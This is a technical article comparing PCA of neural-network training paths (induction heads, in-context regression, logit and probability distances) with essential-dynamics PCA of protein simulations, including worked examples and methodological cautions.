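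The smaller matrix contains everything needed for the scores. Suppose u is an eigenvector of G with length one and a positive eigenvalue μ, so that Gu = μu. Multiplying both sides by Xᵀ gives

XᵀX(Xᵀu) = μ(Xᵀu)

This means that Xᵀu is an eigenvector of the covariance matrix, with eigenvalue μ/T. Its length is √μ, so the principal component is a = Xᵀu/√μ. The scores along it are

Xa = XXᵀu/√μ = √μ u

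The score curve is therefore √μ times the eigenvector of the small matrix. An analyst who wants only the curves doesn't need to compute the components. The components help identify which inputs are responsible for a movement, and one multiplication by Xᵀ recovers them.

The score curves depend only on the distances between checkpoints. The squared distance between checkpoints s and t is G_ss + G_tt − 2G_st, and for centred data one can recover G from all the distances. Two quite different sets of outputs with the same distances between checkpoints would therefore give the same curves, apart from their signs.

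The shortcut does not help when there are more rows than columns. For the 24 stacked runs of Carroll and colleagues, G would have 2.8 billion entries, while the covariance matrix would have only 67 million. They used a singular value decomposition, a standard method that computes the components and scores together directly from X.

The saving is greatest for weights, because the size of G does not depend on the number of columns. *Global Low-Rank, Local Full-Rank* (2026) applies trajectory PCA to the weights of networks with up to 2.2 million parameters. At that size, a full covariance matrix would have 4.8 trillion entries. *Mode Dynamics* (2026) decomposes the changes in weights from one checkpoint to the next, so 51 checkpoints give at most 50 modes, however many weights there are.

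### A network that learns in two stages

The ICLR Blogposts tutorial describes a hypothetical model that learns half of its data first and then the other half. Each half is represented by one number, which is 0 before the model has learned that half and 1 afterwards. Three checkpoints then have the outputs (0,0), (1,0) and (1,1).

The column means are 2/3 and 1/3. After subtracting them, each column has a variance of 2/9 and the covariance between the columns is 1/9. The eigenvectors of the covariance matrix are (1,1)/√2, with eigenvalue 1/3, and (1,−1)/√2, with eigenvalue 1/9. They explain 75% and 25% of the variance.

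| Checkpoint | Outputs | Centred outputs | Score on component 1 | Score on component 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (0,0) | (−0.67, −0.33) | −0.71 | −0.24 |
| First half learned | (1,0) | (0.33, −0.33) | 0 | 0.47 |
| Both halves learned | (1,1) | (0.33, 0.67) | 0.71 | −0.24 |

The score on component 1 measures overall progress and rises steadily. The score on component 2 measures how far the first half is ahead of the second. It rises while the model learns the first half, then falls back after the switch as the model learns the second.

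Two dimensions, one for each half of the data, are enough to describe this model, as the tutorial states. Within that plane, the PCA axes are the sum of the two halves and their difference, so neither component stands for one half. A researcher who expected each component to correspond to one thing the model had learned would misread both curves.

The inner products give the same answer. For these three checkpoints,

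G = (1/9) × [5, −1, −4; −1, 2, −1; −4, −1, 5]

with semicolons separating the rows. Multiplying G by (−1, 0, 1) returns the same vector, so its eigenvalue is 1. Multiplying G by (−1, 2, −1) returns a third of that vector, so its eigenvalue is 1/3. Scaling each eigenvector to length one and multiplying by the square root of its eigenvalue gives the two columns of scores in the table.

Using G saves no work with only two outputs. If each half contained 5,000 inputs, the covariance matrix would grow to 10,000 by 10,000, but G would still be three by three. Every entry of G would be 5,000 times larger, so the scores would be about 71 times larger and the percentages would stay the same.

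If the model learned both halves at the same pace, its outputs would go (0,0), (0.5,0.5), (1,1), and a single component would explain all the variance. If it learned the second half first, the score on component 2 would have the same shape with the opposite sign. Signs are arbitrary, so to tell which half came first, one also has to look at the component's entries, which are positive for one half and negative for the other. A turn in the second score does not prove that there was a switch, since a random walk can produce one too.

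The example also shows why step 4 includes centring. Hoogland and colleagues write the covariance matrix as AAᵀ, where A has one column per checkpoint, and do not show the mean being subtracted. They probably did subtract it, since most PCA software does so automatically. Their language model also has scores of 109 and −31 on the first component at two different steps, a change of sign that would be surprising if that component mainly recorded the average output. (The formula also leaves out the division by T, but this affects neither the components nor their percentages.)

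Without centring, the calculation finds directions in which the points are far from zero, rather than far from one another. In the two-stage example, the first component would tilt from (0.71, 0.71) to (0.85, 0.53), and its share would rise from 75% to 87%. If 10 were added to both outputs at every checkpoint, the path would keep the same shape, but the first uncentred component would account for 99.95% of the total. A reader could easily mistake that figure for evidence that training follows a nearly straight line, but it mostly reflects how far the outputs are from zero.

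### Counterparts of atoms, frames and forces

The items in the PCA table match well between the two fields, but the processes that generate the numbers match less well. The most important difference is in what the forces act on. In a protein, they act on the atoms whose coordinates enter the PCA, but in training the gradient acts on the weights, while the PCA uses the outputs. Two networks with different weights can give identical outputs on all n inputs, and the next update may still move their outputs in different directions.

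| Protein simulation | Training run | How well they match |
|---|---|---|
| One coordinate of an atom | One output on one fixed input | Well, but the researcher chooses the inputs |
| Frame | Checkpoint, described by its outputs | Well |
| Molecule | Network with a fixed architecture | Partly: a molecule comes with its own list of atoms, but a network has no fixed list of inputs |
| Force field | Loss function and training data | Partly: they act on the weights, not the outputs |
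| Time step | One update of the weights | Partly: an update has no physical duration |
| Repeat simulation with new velocities | Repeat run with a new random seed | Well |
| Known crystal structure | Ideal predictor, such as ridge regression | Well |
| Drift of the whole molecule | Equal shift of all the logits at a position | Partly |
| Tumbling of the whole molecule | None | No counterpart |
| Atomic mass | None | No counterpart |
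| Equilibrium at a fixed temperature | None | No counterpart: training moves the network away from its starting point |
| Bonds and dense packing, which create near-constraints | None known | No established counterpart |

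## What the leading components of transformer training have been found to mean

Protein researchers can see what motion a component describes by converting it back into protein shapes, as Amadei and colleagues did with the active site of lysozyme. But these shapes show only how the protein moved in the simulation, which uses approximate forces.

In the work on T4 lysozyme that Hayward and de Groot describe, crystal structures gave the same closing and twisting motions as the simulations. Errors in a force field could not have produced this agreement, because the crystal structures do not depend on one. A slow drift during the simulation could not easily have produced it either, because the crystal structures have no order in time.

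The test applies only to proteins that have crystallised in several shapes. It confirms the direction of a motion, but not its purpose. T4 lysozyme does open and close, but only other experiments can show that it must do so to work.

Neural networks have no collection of crystal structures, so the three transformer studies relied on other outside evidence. They also interpreted different things: a turn in the path, points that the path seems to circle, and a single component.

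### A turn in the path and induction heads

Olsson and colleagues studied how language models learn to use the text they have already received. A model usually predicts the 500th token of a passage better than the 50th because it has more earlier text to use. The researchers call this improvement in-context learning and measure it as the difference in average loss between those two positions.

They suspected that most of it came from a mechanism called an induction head. A transformer is built in layers, and each layer contains several attention heads, which copy information from earlier tokens to the current one. Suppose a passage contains "Mrs Dursley" and later "Mrs" again, and treat each word as one token. The mechanism then takes two steps:

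1. A head in an early layer copies information about each token to the token after it. The information stored at "Dursley" now includes the fact that "Mrs" came before it.
2. A head in a later layer matches the current "Mrs" with that stored information and raises the logit for "Dursley".

The head in the second step is the induction head. It works even if this pair of words never appeared in training, and even on random tokens. Olsson and colleagues therefore found induction heads by giving each model a repeated sequence of random tokens. They looked for heads that put their attention weight on the token that followed the current one in the earlier copy, and that raised that token's logit. Since the mechanism needs two heads in succession, an ordinary one-layer transformer cannot contain it.

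The 12 small models had between one and six layers, and each was trained on about 10 billion tokens. Half had only attention layers, and the others also had the standard layers that process each token separately. The six larger models ranged from 13 million to 13 billion parameters.

In the models with more than one layer, in-context learning appeared abruptly, early in training. The difference in loss rose from below 0.15 to about 0.4 within a short window, then stayed roughly constant. A loss lower by 0.4 means that the model gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability, on a geometric average. In the same window, induction heads formed, the loss curve had a small bump, and the path on the first two principal components of the per-token losses turned sharply. The one-layer models had no induction heads, little in-context learning and no sharp turn.

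This agreement is not circular, because Olsson and colleagues chose the window from the in-context learning curve rather than from the PCA plot. They put the window at roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens in their main argument, but put the change at about 1 to 3 billion when they describe the small models.

The training settings also changed around the time of the turn. The learning rate, which controls the size of each update, rose over the first 1.5 billion tokens, and weight decay, which shrinks the weights, was reduced at about 5 billion. Olsson and colleagues conclude that neither change caused the turn. The one-layer models support this conclusion because they trained on the same schedule and did not turn.

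The researchers compared a model's losses before and after the window on the opening paragraph of a Harry Potter book. Most of the large changes involved repeated text. The model became much better at predicting the end of "The Dursleys", a phrase that occurs several times. It became worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed both earlier uses of "Mrs". This mistake is more informative than the improvements because it would be expected from a model that had just acquired induction heads, but not from one that was simply getting better at English. However, a single paragraph is only an illustration.

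Two further experiments tested whether induction heads cause in-context learning. In one, Olsson and colleagues removed heads from trained models and found that, in small models with only attention layers, almost all of the in-context learning depended on the induction heads.

In the other, they changed the architecture. An attention head decides which earlier tokens to draw on by comparing the current token with a "key" stored at each earlier one. They let each head mix the key of a token with the key of the token before it:

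new key at position j = s × (key at j) + (1 − s) × (key at j − 1)

The model learns s, a number between 0 and 1, during training. A single layer can now match on the preceding token, so it can do the work of an induction head by itself. One-layer models with this change developed in-context learning, and two-layer models developed it earlier than they did without it.

Neither experiment acts on a principal component. In the closest measurement, the researchers recorded how the loss on individual tokens changed for each head they removed, then projected these changes onto the difference between the model's losses before and after the window. A head scores highly if removing it moves the model back or forward along the direction of the turn. In small attention-only models, the induction heads appeared to be responsible for the turn. One six-layer model was a partial exception, because removing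 another kind of head had an effect similar to reversing the turn. Olsson and colleagues list this head among their unexplained findings.

The researchers did not repeat the removals on the six larger models, for which they had only 14 or 15 checkpoints each. They also point out that induction heads and in-context learning might have a common cause. At this point the models may learn to combine the work of different layers, which would make many mechanisms possible at once. The path therefore very probably turns when the models develop something that needs more than one layer, and in small models induction heads are a large part of it.

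Olsson and colleagues did not interpret either component individually. A turn in the plane of the two components shows that the direction of learning has changed, and researchers can date and explain that turn without knowing what each component means.

### Points that the path circles

Hoogland and colleagues studied a language model much like the smallest of these, with two attention layers and 3.4 million weights. They trained it for 50,000 steps on about 5 billion tokens. Their other model, with about 50,000 weights, performed in-context linear regression. They trained it for 500,000 steps, repeating the training with five random seeds.

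They divided the training into stages using a separate measure, the local learning coefficient, which estimates a model's complexity from the shape of the loss around its current weights. In the first 900 steps, the language model learned which tokens commonly follow one another. It then learned common sequences of three or four tokens. From step 6,500, it formed heads that draw on the previous token, which is the first step of the induction mechanism. Induction heads formed between steps 8,500 and 17,000.

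Hoogland and colleagues warn that "the principal components may not be directly interpretable". They looked instead for what they call forms, which are points in function space that the training path circles.

At any point of a smooth curve one can draw the circle that fits the curve best there. The centre of this circle normally moves as one travels along the curve. Where the centre comes to a halt, the curve behaves for a while like an orbit around a fixed point. The top of the parabola y = 1 − x² is an example. The best-fitting circle there has its centre at (0, ½), and the squared distance from that centre to the curve is

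x² + (½ − x²)² = ¼ + x⁴

At x = 0.1, the squared distance has grown only from 0.25 to 0.2501. The squared distance from the origin has changed about a hundred times as much, from 1 to 0.9901.

The researchers drew these circles for the smoothed path in three planes, one for each pair of the first three components. They recorded a form when the centres in all three planes stopped moving at the same step and were consistent with a single point in three dimensions. A sharp corner counts as an orbit of radius zero, with the corner as its centre.

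A form is a combination of the three components, though usually not a state that the network passes through. Like a checkpoint, it can be written as a list of 10,000 numbers, one for each text position in the analysis. Hoogland and colleagues interpreted the forms by looking at the positions with the most extreme numbers.

The language model had one form at step 7,000. Many of its highest values were at positions where the next token begins with a space, starting a new word. Many of its lowest were in the middle of a word, such as "plaintiff" or "portrait". The paper describes the form as a rule of thumb in favour of keeping words short.

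The extreme values of the other form, at step 17,700, often fell on what the paper calls induction patterns, where the current token has occurred earlier in the text and the same token follows it both times. In one example, the two occurrences are 56 tokens apart in a passage that mentions Jupiter's moon Europa twice. Induction patterns were more common at positions with values at least 1.5 standard deviations above the mean than at text positions in general.

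The coordinates of the two forms show how these readings relate to the components:

| Form | Score on components 1, 2 and 3 | Share of squared length on each |
|---|---|---|
| Step 7,000 | 99, −5, 14 | 98%, 0.2%, 2% |
| Step 17,700 | −21, 33, 30 | 18%, 45%, 37% |

The form at step 7,000 lies almost exactly along the first component, and the two have similar extreme values in the reported counts, so the form's interpretation also applies to the component. The largest movement in this model's outputs apparently has a lot to do with whether a word is ending or continuing. The form at step 17,700 is a mixture of all three components. Its link with induction patterns does not carry over to the second component, and the reported counts distinguish that component from the form.

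One reason to doubt this reading is that if 10,000 text positions are sorted by almost any number, those at the top are likely to have something in common, and a person looking at them will probably find it. Another is that whether a token begins with a space is one of the most basic distinctions in English text. In the reading's favour, the form at step 7,000 has opposite patterns at its two ends, which the method does not guarantee. The authors accept that the distinction is coarse and that a finer one might reveal more.

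The evidence linking the form at step 17,700 to induction is mixed. Induction patterns are common among both its highest and its lowest values, so it cannot simply represent higher logits wherever copying would help. Some of the lowest values come from an odd case in which both tokens of the pattern are the symbol that replaces unreadable characters. The researchers also already knew that this model learns induction heads, so they had a reason to look for this pattern. However, the timing fits, because a separate measurement showed that the two heads that became induction heads began to show their typical behaviour in the stage that ended at step 17,000.

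The timing of the forms is less consistent across the two models:

| Model | End of stage (step) | Form near it (step) |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 900 | none |
| Language | 6,500 | 7,000 |
| Language | 8,500 | none |
| Language | 17,000 | 17,700 |
| Regression | 1,000 | 2,500 |
| Regression | 40,000 | 34,500 |
| Regression | 126,000 | 106,100 |
| Regression | 320,000 | none |

The regression model also has a form at step 168,900, in the middle of a stage, and the paper interprets this as a hint that the stage has two parts. Forms can therefore support boundaries found by another measure, but a researcher relying on forms alone would miss some boundaries and misplace others.

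Hoogland and colleagues offer a simple model of why a path might circle a point. In their model, some inputs have a rule of thumb that is easy to reach but is not the right answer. On those inputs, the gradient points mainly towards the rule. The network gets as close to the rule as it can and then stops, while it continues to improve on all the other inputs. The loss keeps falling smoothly even though part of the learning has paused.

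This would explain why the language model's loss curve has no clear plateau at either form, but only if the network's distance from the rule levels off very gently, as x⁴ does in the parabola example. The model shows how a form could arise, but it does not establish that the language model was following a rule about short words.

Hoogland and colleagues did not interpret the four forms in the regression model. Yet one would expect interpretation to be easiest for regression, because statisticians know the best possible predictions and can calculate them without a neural network.

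### Memorised rules and ridge regression

Carroll and colleagues used these known solutions. In their version of the task, the hidden rule t and each x are lists of eight numbers. Each y is the sum of the products of matching entries in t and x, plus noise with variance σ² = 0.125.

Of the 24 networks, 23 have lists of rules that differ in length, and each longer list contains all the rules in the shorter ones. The remaining network has a new rule for every sequence. Each network trains for 150,000 steps.

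There are two ideal ways to estimate the hidden rule from the earlier pairs. Ridge regression assumes only that the numbers in the rule come from a bell curve:

estimate = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹ Xᵀy

Here X is the table whose rows are the earlier inputs, y is the list of their answers, and I is the identity matrix, with ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The estimate is zero when there are no earlier pairs.

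The other method takes a weighted average of the rules on the network's list, where the weight of each rule t_m depends on its errors on the earlier pairs:

weight of t_m = exp(−(sum of squared errors of t_m) / 2σ²)

Carroll and colleagues call this the discrete minimum mean squared error predictor, or more simply, the "memorising predictor". It gives the most accurate predictions possible when the network is given only rules from its list, while ridge regression is the most accurate when every rule is new.

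A version with one number instead of eight shows how the two predictors differ. Suppose the list contains the rules 1 and −1, and the network sees a single pair with x = 1. If the true rule is 1 and there happens to be no noise, then y = 1. The memorising predictor estimates almost exactly 1, and ridge regression estimates 1/1.125 = 0.89.

Now suppose the true rule is 0.7, which is not on the list, so that y = 0.7. The weights are exp(−0.09/0.25) = 0.70 for the rule 1 and exp(−2.89/0.25) = 0.00001 for the rule −1. The memorising predictor again estimates almost exactly 1, while ridge regression estimates 0.62. With more pairs, the ridge regression estimate approaches 0.7, but the memorising predictor's estimate stays at 1.

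At the end of training, the networks with up to 128 rules behaved much like the memorising predictor, those with 362 or more behaved like ridge regression, and those with 182 and 256 fell between the two. For the networks with 16 to 128 rules, the loss on new rules first fell towards that of ridge regression, then rose again as the networks specialised in their own lists. This loss was lowest at step 2,570 with 16 rules and at step 14,700 with 128 rules.

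In the joint PCA, the score on the first component closely followed each network's loss on the rule that all the lists share, so it measures general progress. The second component followed the difference between the memorising predictor and ridge regression. Networks with few rules went straight to the memorising predictor, and those with many went straight to ridge regression. Networks in between bent towards ridge regression and then turned away, and their score on the second component turned at about the step where their loss on new rules was lowest.

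The choice of runs partly explains this result. Of the 24 runs, 12 ended near the memorising predictor and 10 near ridge regression, so a leading component was likely to separate these two groups. The choice of runs does not explain the detour, however, because it does not force a network that will end as a memoriser to approach ridge regression first.

Carroll and colleagues say they interpret the turning points in the detour only because the loss on new rules has the same trend, since turning points in such plots can appear without any meaningful cause. That loss is good supporting evidence because it comes from sequences that were not used in the PCA and whose rules the networks had not trained on (except for the network that always received new ones).

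Averaging the absolute values of a component's entries at each of the 16 positions in a sequence measures how much each prediction contributes to that component. By this measure, the third, fourth and fifth predictions contributed most to the second component. The first two contributed strongly to the third component, and later predictions to the fourth.

This fits the interpretation, because the two methods should differ most in their early predictions. It takes about eight pairs to determine a rule with eight unknown numbers, so ridge regression's estimate is still uncertain after three or four. The memorising predictor needs fewer pairs because it only has to pick one rule from a list. The fully trained networks also differed most from one another in these early predictions. The averages ignore signs, so they show where the component acts but not in which direction.

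The researchers ran the same analysis on three smaller architectures, where the switch from memorising to ridge regression happened at slightly shorter lists.

The comparison covers only the networks' behaviour on sequences that share one rule. Carroll and colleagues say it is unclear whether the networks match the ideal predictors on every possible sequence. A network could also give the same answers as ridge regression without doing the same calculation.

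The PCA also does not explain the detour through ridge regression. A proposed explanation is that ridge regression is the simpler solution and memorising the more accurate one, and that longer training shifts the balance towards accuracy. If so, every network with a finite list should eventually leave ridge regression, but those with the longest lists had not done so by the end of training. Perhaps they were too small to memorise so many rules, needed more training, or had lost the ability to change. Their paths on the first two components would look much the same in each case.

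### Comparing the evidence

A known predictor is useful because it can show that the researcher's interpretation is wrong. The formula for ridge regression determines its position on the plot before anyone looks at the networks, and that position could have been far from all the paths. The one-layer models gave Olsson and colleagues a similar test, because a sharp turn in those models' paths would have ruled out induction heads as the general explanation.

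Hoogland and colleagues did not put their word rule to such a test. They found it by examining the same list of numbers they then used to support it. A stricter procedure would be to choose a description using half of the text positions, then count how often it holds in the other half. Researchers could also apply the same counts to random combinations of the leading components to see how often an arbitrary direction looks meaningful.

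However, known predictors are available only for artificial tasks. Nobody has a formula for the ideal prediction of English text, although simple reference points can be calculated, such as a predictor based only on how often each token follows another. Hoogland and colleagues compared their language model with those frequencies, and it came closest to them at about step 900, the end of the first stage. They used this result to interpret the stage rather than a component. Projecting such a predictor onto the components, as Carroll and colleagues did with ridge regression, would allow the same kind of check for language models.

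The studies that interpreted a form or a component were also limited to small models, with fewer than 4 million parameters, whereas Olsson and colleagues saw the turn in models of up to 13 billion.

None of the three studies tested whether a component matters by changing a network's movement along it. Olsson and colleagues removed attention heads and showed that induction heads matter for in-context learning, but this does not show that a principal component matters. A direct test might penalise a network during training whenever its outputs moved towards ridge regression along the second component. If the networks with 16 to 128 rules still learned their lists just as quickly, the detour would be a by-product of training rather than a necessary step.

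Protein researchers do something similar when they push a simulated molecule along its essential coordinates. A network is harder to steer this way because many different changes to the weights would produce the same movement along a component. An experimenter would have to show that the result came from that movement and not from other effects of the new weights.

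## Removing irrelevant motion and choosing how to measure distance

PCA counts every change in the coordinates as movement, so the researcher has to decide beforehand which changes matter. Drifting and tumbling don't change a simulated protein's shape, but they move all the atoms at once, so they could easily dominate the leading components if left in the data. A network's outputs can also change without affecting its predictions.

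### Fitting the frames

Protein researchers usually remove drift and tumbling by fitting each frame to a reference structure. They shift the frame to align its centre with the reference's, then rotate it to minimise the sum of the squared distances between matching atoms. Amadei and colleagues used the first frame as the reference and fitted the alpha carbons, even when they later analysed all the atoms. Drift and tumbling take up three dimensions each, so removing them should leave at least six eigenvalues close to zero.

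They wrote that the precise method of removing overall motion was not important, and that one could equally well remove the molecule's overall momentum and angular momentum at every step of the simulation. The two methods agree for a rigid body but not necessarily for a flexible one. A flexible molecule can turn with no angular momentum by bending and twisting, as a falling cat does, so no single rule separates its rotation from its changes of shape. The GROMACS manual warns that the reference structure influences the covariance matrix, and advises choosing one that is representative of the frames.

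Fitting can create correlations that the molecule does not have. Suppose four atoms lie on a line and only the last one moves, 4 units to the right. This moves the centre of the four 1 unit to the right. Fitting shifts the centre back, so the last atom appears to have moved 3 units to the right and the other three 1 unit to the left. The covariance matrix then records the three stationary atoms as moving together, in the opposite direction to the fourth.

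The error shrinks as the number of atoms grows, but in proteins whole tails and loops can move. If five amino acids at the end of a chain of 129 swing out by 20 ångströms (an ångström is 10⁻¹⁰ metres), the centre of the alpha carbons moves by about 0.8 ångströms. Shifting the centre back moves the rest of the protein by the same amount in the opposite direction.

Theobald and Wuttke (2008), in *Accurate Structural Correlations from Maximum Likelihood Superpositions*, measured the effect on artificial data. They generated 300 versions of a protein by displacing its atoms at random, some much further than others, with no correlation between any two. They then shifted and rotated each version at random and realigned them all by least squares. The first principal component showed a substantial collective motion, although they had put none in. Leaving the five most variable amino acids out of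 the fit did not remove it. When they repeated the test with strong correlations built in, least squares produced nearly the same false pattern.

They trace the error to two assumptions behind least squares, that all atoms vary equally and that they vary independently. They call running PCA after such a fit "logically contradictory" because PCA measures the correlations that the fit assumes are absent. Their alternative, a maximum likelihood fit, estimates the alignment and the covariance matrix together, so that very mobile atoms have less influence. It recovered the true pattern in both tests. The tests suited the method, since the random displacements came from a Gaussian distribution, which the maximum likelihood calculation also assumes.

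The two kinds of fit give similar results when all the atoms vary about equally and the correlations are weak. The claim by Amadei and colleagues therefore probably holds well enough for a compact protein with a stable core. It is more doubtful for their own vacuum simulation, where a strand at one end of the chain dominated the motion, because a fit to all the alpha carbons would have spread some of that strand's movement over the rest of the molecule.

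### Distances and angles

An analyst can avoid fitting by describing the protein with quantities that stay the same when it drifts or turns. *JED* (David, Singam and Jacobs, 2017) presents a program that runs PCA on the distances between pairs of alpha carbons. Using every pair makes the covariance matrix much larger. For lysozyme's 129 alpha carbons, it grows from about 150,000 entries for the 387 coordinates to 68 million for the 8,256 pairwise distances. David and Jacobs add that the components become hard to interpret with more than about ten amino acids, and find the approach most useful for small subsets of atoms.

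Describing a structure by the distances between its atoms suits small molecules better than large ones. *Low dimensional representations along intrinsic reaction coordinates and molecular dynamics trajectories* compares distances with fitted positions for a ten-atom complex of nitrous oxide and acrylonitrile as it rotates about a bond. The first component explained 93.3% of the variance with distances and about 82% with fitted positions. A rotating atom follows an arc, which a single straight axis cannot describe. The higher figure does not by itself prove that distances describe the motion better, because changing the coordinates also changes what the variance measures. Distances also cannot distinguish a molecule from its mirror image.

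*Coupling causality and interpretable machine learning to reveal the reaction coordinate* describes a copper catalyst so flexible that the researchers could not align it properly. PCA on its atomic positions did not separate the starting material, the transition state and the product. When the researchers switched to the lengths, angles and torsions of a simplified model, PCA separated the starting material from the product.

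PCA can also be run on a protein's angles instead of its atomic positions. The backbone atoms of one amino acid have 15 coordinates, but two angles of rotation describe most of their freedom to move. When van Aalten and colleagues ran PCA on these angles for two small proteins, each leading component involved only a few large rotations. A large rotation usually came with an opposite one next to it that partly cancelled it. They could not see this mechanism in the analysis of positions. However, PCA on angles gives the same weight to a small rotation in the middle of a chain, which can swing half the protein, as to the same rotation near the end, which moves only a few atoms.

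Orientation can also be relevant. *Representation choice shapes the interpretation of protein conformational dynamics* (2026) examines pairs of proteins that bind to each other while hardly changing shape. The paper describes orientation by an axis and an angle of rotation, and the axis carried most of the information that distinguished bound from unbound pairs. Fitting each protein separately and keeping only its internal shape would have discarded that information.

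### Weighting the coordinates

GROMACS offers PCA with or without mass weighting. Without mass weighting, every selected atom counts equally, so the choice of atoms still affects how much weight each part of the protein gets. An all-atom analysis gives a large amino acid more influence than a small one because it has more atoms, and an analysis of only the alpha carbons gives the side chains no weight.

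For the largest motions of a folded protein, this choice makes little difference, as the lysozyme comparison suggested. Van Aalten and colleagues got nearly the same alpha-carbon components when they added either a point for each side chain or the rest of the backbone. Side chains are attached to the backbone, so they have to move with it.

A more drastic reweighting divides each coordinate by its standard deviation, which turns the covariance matrix into a correlation matrix. David and colleagues give the example of two helices that swing in step, one with a tenth of the other's amplitude. The smaller swing has only a hundredth of the variance, so an analysis of covariances will probably miss the correlation. Theobald and Wuttke found the opposite problem in a set of ubiquitin structures from nuclear magnetic resonance, where the protein's tail dominated the first covariance component largely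 because the experiment had not determined the tail's position precisely.

The correlation matrix corrects both faults, but it gives equal weight to coordinates that only jitter and coordinates that take part in a large movement. David and colleagues recommend looking at both the covariance and correlation matrices. The same problem arises with a network, where standardising the columns would magnify outputs that training hardly changed.

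### Redundancy in weights and logits

A network has no position or orientation in space, but different weights can describe the same function. Take a network with two hidden units that computes

f(x) = 2·r(x) + 5·r(3x)

where r leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. The weights into the hidden units are (1, 3) and the weights out of them are (2, 5). Listing the units in the other order gives (3, 1) and (5, 2). The two lists of weights lie √26 = 5.1 apart, yet every output is the same. A layer of 512 units has 512! possible orders, a number with more than 1,100 digits.

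Reordering units matters little within a single run, because training changes the weights gradually and each unit normally keeps its place in the list. It matters when comparing runs that started from different random weights, since two networks may have learned the same thing with their units in a different order. Rescaling weights can matter even within a run. In this example, multiplying the weight into a unit by 10 and dividing the weight out of it by 10 leaves the function unchanged.

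Function space removes both redundancies at no cost. Equivalent weights give identical outputs, so the analyst has nothing to align and cannot introduce false correlations by aligning it badly. (Internal changes that have not yet affected any output do become invisible.)

Logits introduce another redundancy, because adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. For example, the logits (2, 1, 0) and (7, 6, 5) both give probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. Adding 5 to every logit multiplies every exponential by e⁵, which cancels when each exponential is divided by their sum. As points in PCA, however, the two sets of logits are √(25 + 25 + 25) = 8.66 apart. The loss depends only on the probabilities, so it doesn't constrain how far the logits shift together.

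Subtracting the mean of the logits at each position in the text fixes this, because it turns both sets into (1, 0, −1). This is the same operation as centring a molecule, and it has a similar side effect. Suppose 4,000 tokens in a vocabulary of 5,000 almost never occur, and early in training their logits all fall by 5 while the others stay the same. The mean falls by 4, so after the subtraction the 4,000 logits appear to fall by only 1, and the 1,000 that did not change appear to rise by 4.

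Such a result would be false for a molecule, because the other atoms stayed where they were, but it is legitimate for logits, because only the differences between them affect the probabilities. Subtracting the mean does change which columns contribute most to the components. It also requires all the logits at a position. Hoogland and colleagues kept only one per position for their language model, so a shift could not be removed from that table afterwards.

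### What each output measure emphasises

Multiplying all the logits by the same number does change the probabilities. Doubling (2, 1, 0) to (4, 2, 0) raises the first probability from 0.67 to 0.87 without changing the order of the options. Once a network ranks the right answer first on its training examples, it can keep lowering the loss just by making its logits larger. This growth is irrelevant if we only want to know which answer the network ranks first, but it matters a lot if we are studying the network's confidence.

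If the first option is correct, the table shows how far four changes move a checkpoint under three measures. Logit distances are measured after subtracting the mean.

| Change | Logits | Probabilities | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a constant: logits (2, 1, 0) to (7, 6, 5) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Become more confident: logits (2, 1, 0) to (4, 2, 0) | 1.41 | 0.25 | 0.26 |
| Become still surer when nearly certain: logits (10, 5, 0) to (20, 10, 0) | 7.07 | 0.009 | 0.007 |
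| Exchange two wrong options: probabilities (0.2, 0.7, 0.1) to (0.2, 0.1, 0.7) | 2.75 | 0.85 | 0 |

Measured in logits, the third change is five times as large as the second, although it only raises the correct answer's probability from 99.3% to 99.995%. PCA on logits could therefore mostly describe the growth of confidence late in training. Measured in probabilities, the second change is more than 20 times as large as the third.

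When the network gives the correct answer a low probability, small changes in that probability change the loss a lot. A rise from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 is less than 0.001, but it lowers the loss by 2.3. None of the three choices is neutral.

The problem is smaller in the regression experiments of Carroll and colleagues. Their networks predict a quantity directly, so adding a constant to an output changes the prediction. The networks were also trained on squared error, the squared distance between predictions and answers, so PCA on the predictions uses the same kind of distance as training.

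### A distance between predictions

Mao, Griniasty and colleagues (2023), in *The Training Process of Many Deep Networks Explores the Same Low-Dimensional Manifold*, chose a distance designed for probabilities. They trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, in 2,296 configurations that differed in architecture, size, training algorithm, settings and random starting weights. They took about 70 checkpoints from each run and, after discarding some that had failed numerically, had 151,407 models. They represented each model by the ten probabilities it gave for each of 50,000 training images. The ten must add up to one, so the space has 50,000 × 9 = 450,000 dimensions.

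If two models give class c the probabilities p_c and q_c, the Bhattacharyya distance between them is

distance = − average over images of ln(Σ_c √(p_c q_c))

The sum inside the logarithm is 1 when the two predictions are identical and 0 when they have no class in common. For the four changes in the table, the distance is 0, 0.034, 0.003 and 0.32. The distance is unaffected by added constants, increases only slightly when a prediction becomes more certain, and detects when wrong options are exchanged. The distance from a model to the correct labels is exactly half the model's usual training loss.

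The logarithm turns the product of the overlaps for all the images into an average. With so many images, multiplying the overlaps would make almost every pair of models seem to be as far apart as possible. Two models with an overlap of 0.99 on every image are nearly the same, but 0.99 multiplied by itself 50,000 times is about 10⁻²¹⁸.

To find the components, Mao and colleagues put the distances between all m models into a table D and calculated

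W = −½ L D L

where L is the identity matrix with 1/m subtracted from every entry. If D held ordinary squared distances, W would be the matrix G of inner products between checkpoints, and its eigenvectors would give the usual PCA scores. With Bhattacharyya distances, the calculation is called intensive PCA.

Its plots require more careful reading than ordinary ones because some eigenvalues of W can be negative. Separation along the corresponding components reduces the distance between two models. The second component for the CIFAR-10 training images is one of these, so some well-trained models appear more than 4 units from the correct labels on the plot, although their actual distance from them is less than 0.2.

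Three components captured 76% of what the paper calls the explained stress, and 50 captured 98%. On test images, which the networks had not trained on, the figures were 63% and 95%. In a smaller experiment on ImageNet, a larger collection with 1,000 classes, they were 84% and 96%.

These percentages are not explained variance. Stress is calculated from squared eigenvalues:

explained stress = 1 − √(sum of λ² over the omitted components / sum of λ² over all components)

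Squaring makes the combined contribution of many small components very small. If one eigenvalue is 10 and a hundred others are 0.1 each, the first component explains 50% of the variance but 90% of the stress. The 76% therefore can't be compared with the 90% that Amadei and colleagues reported for lysozyme, or the 27.5% that Carroll and colleagues reported for the first two components.

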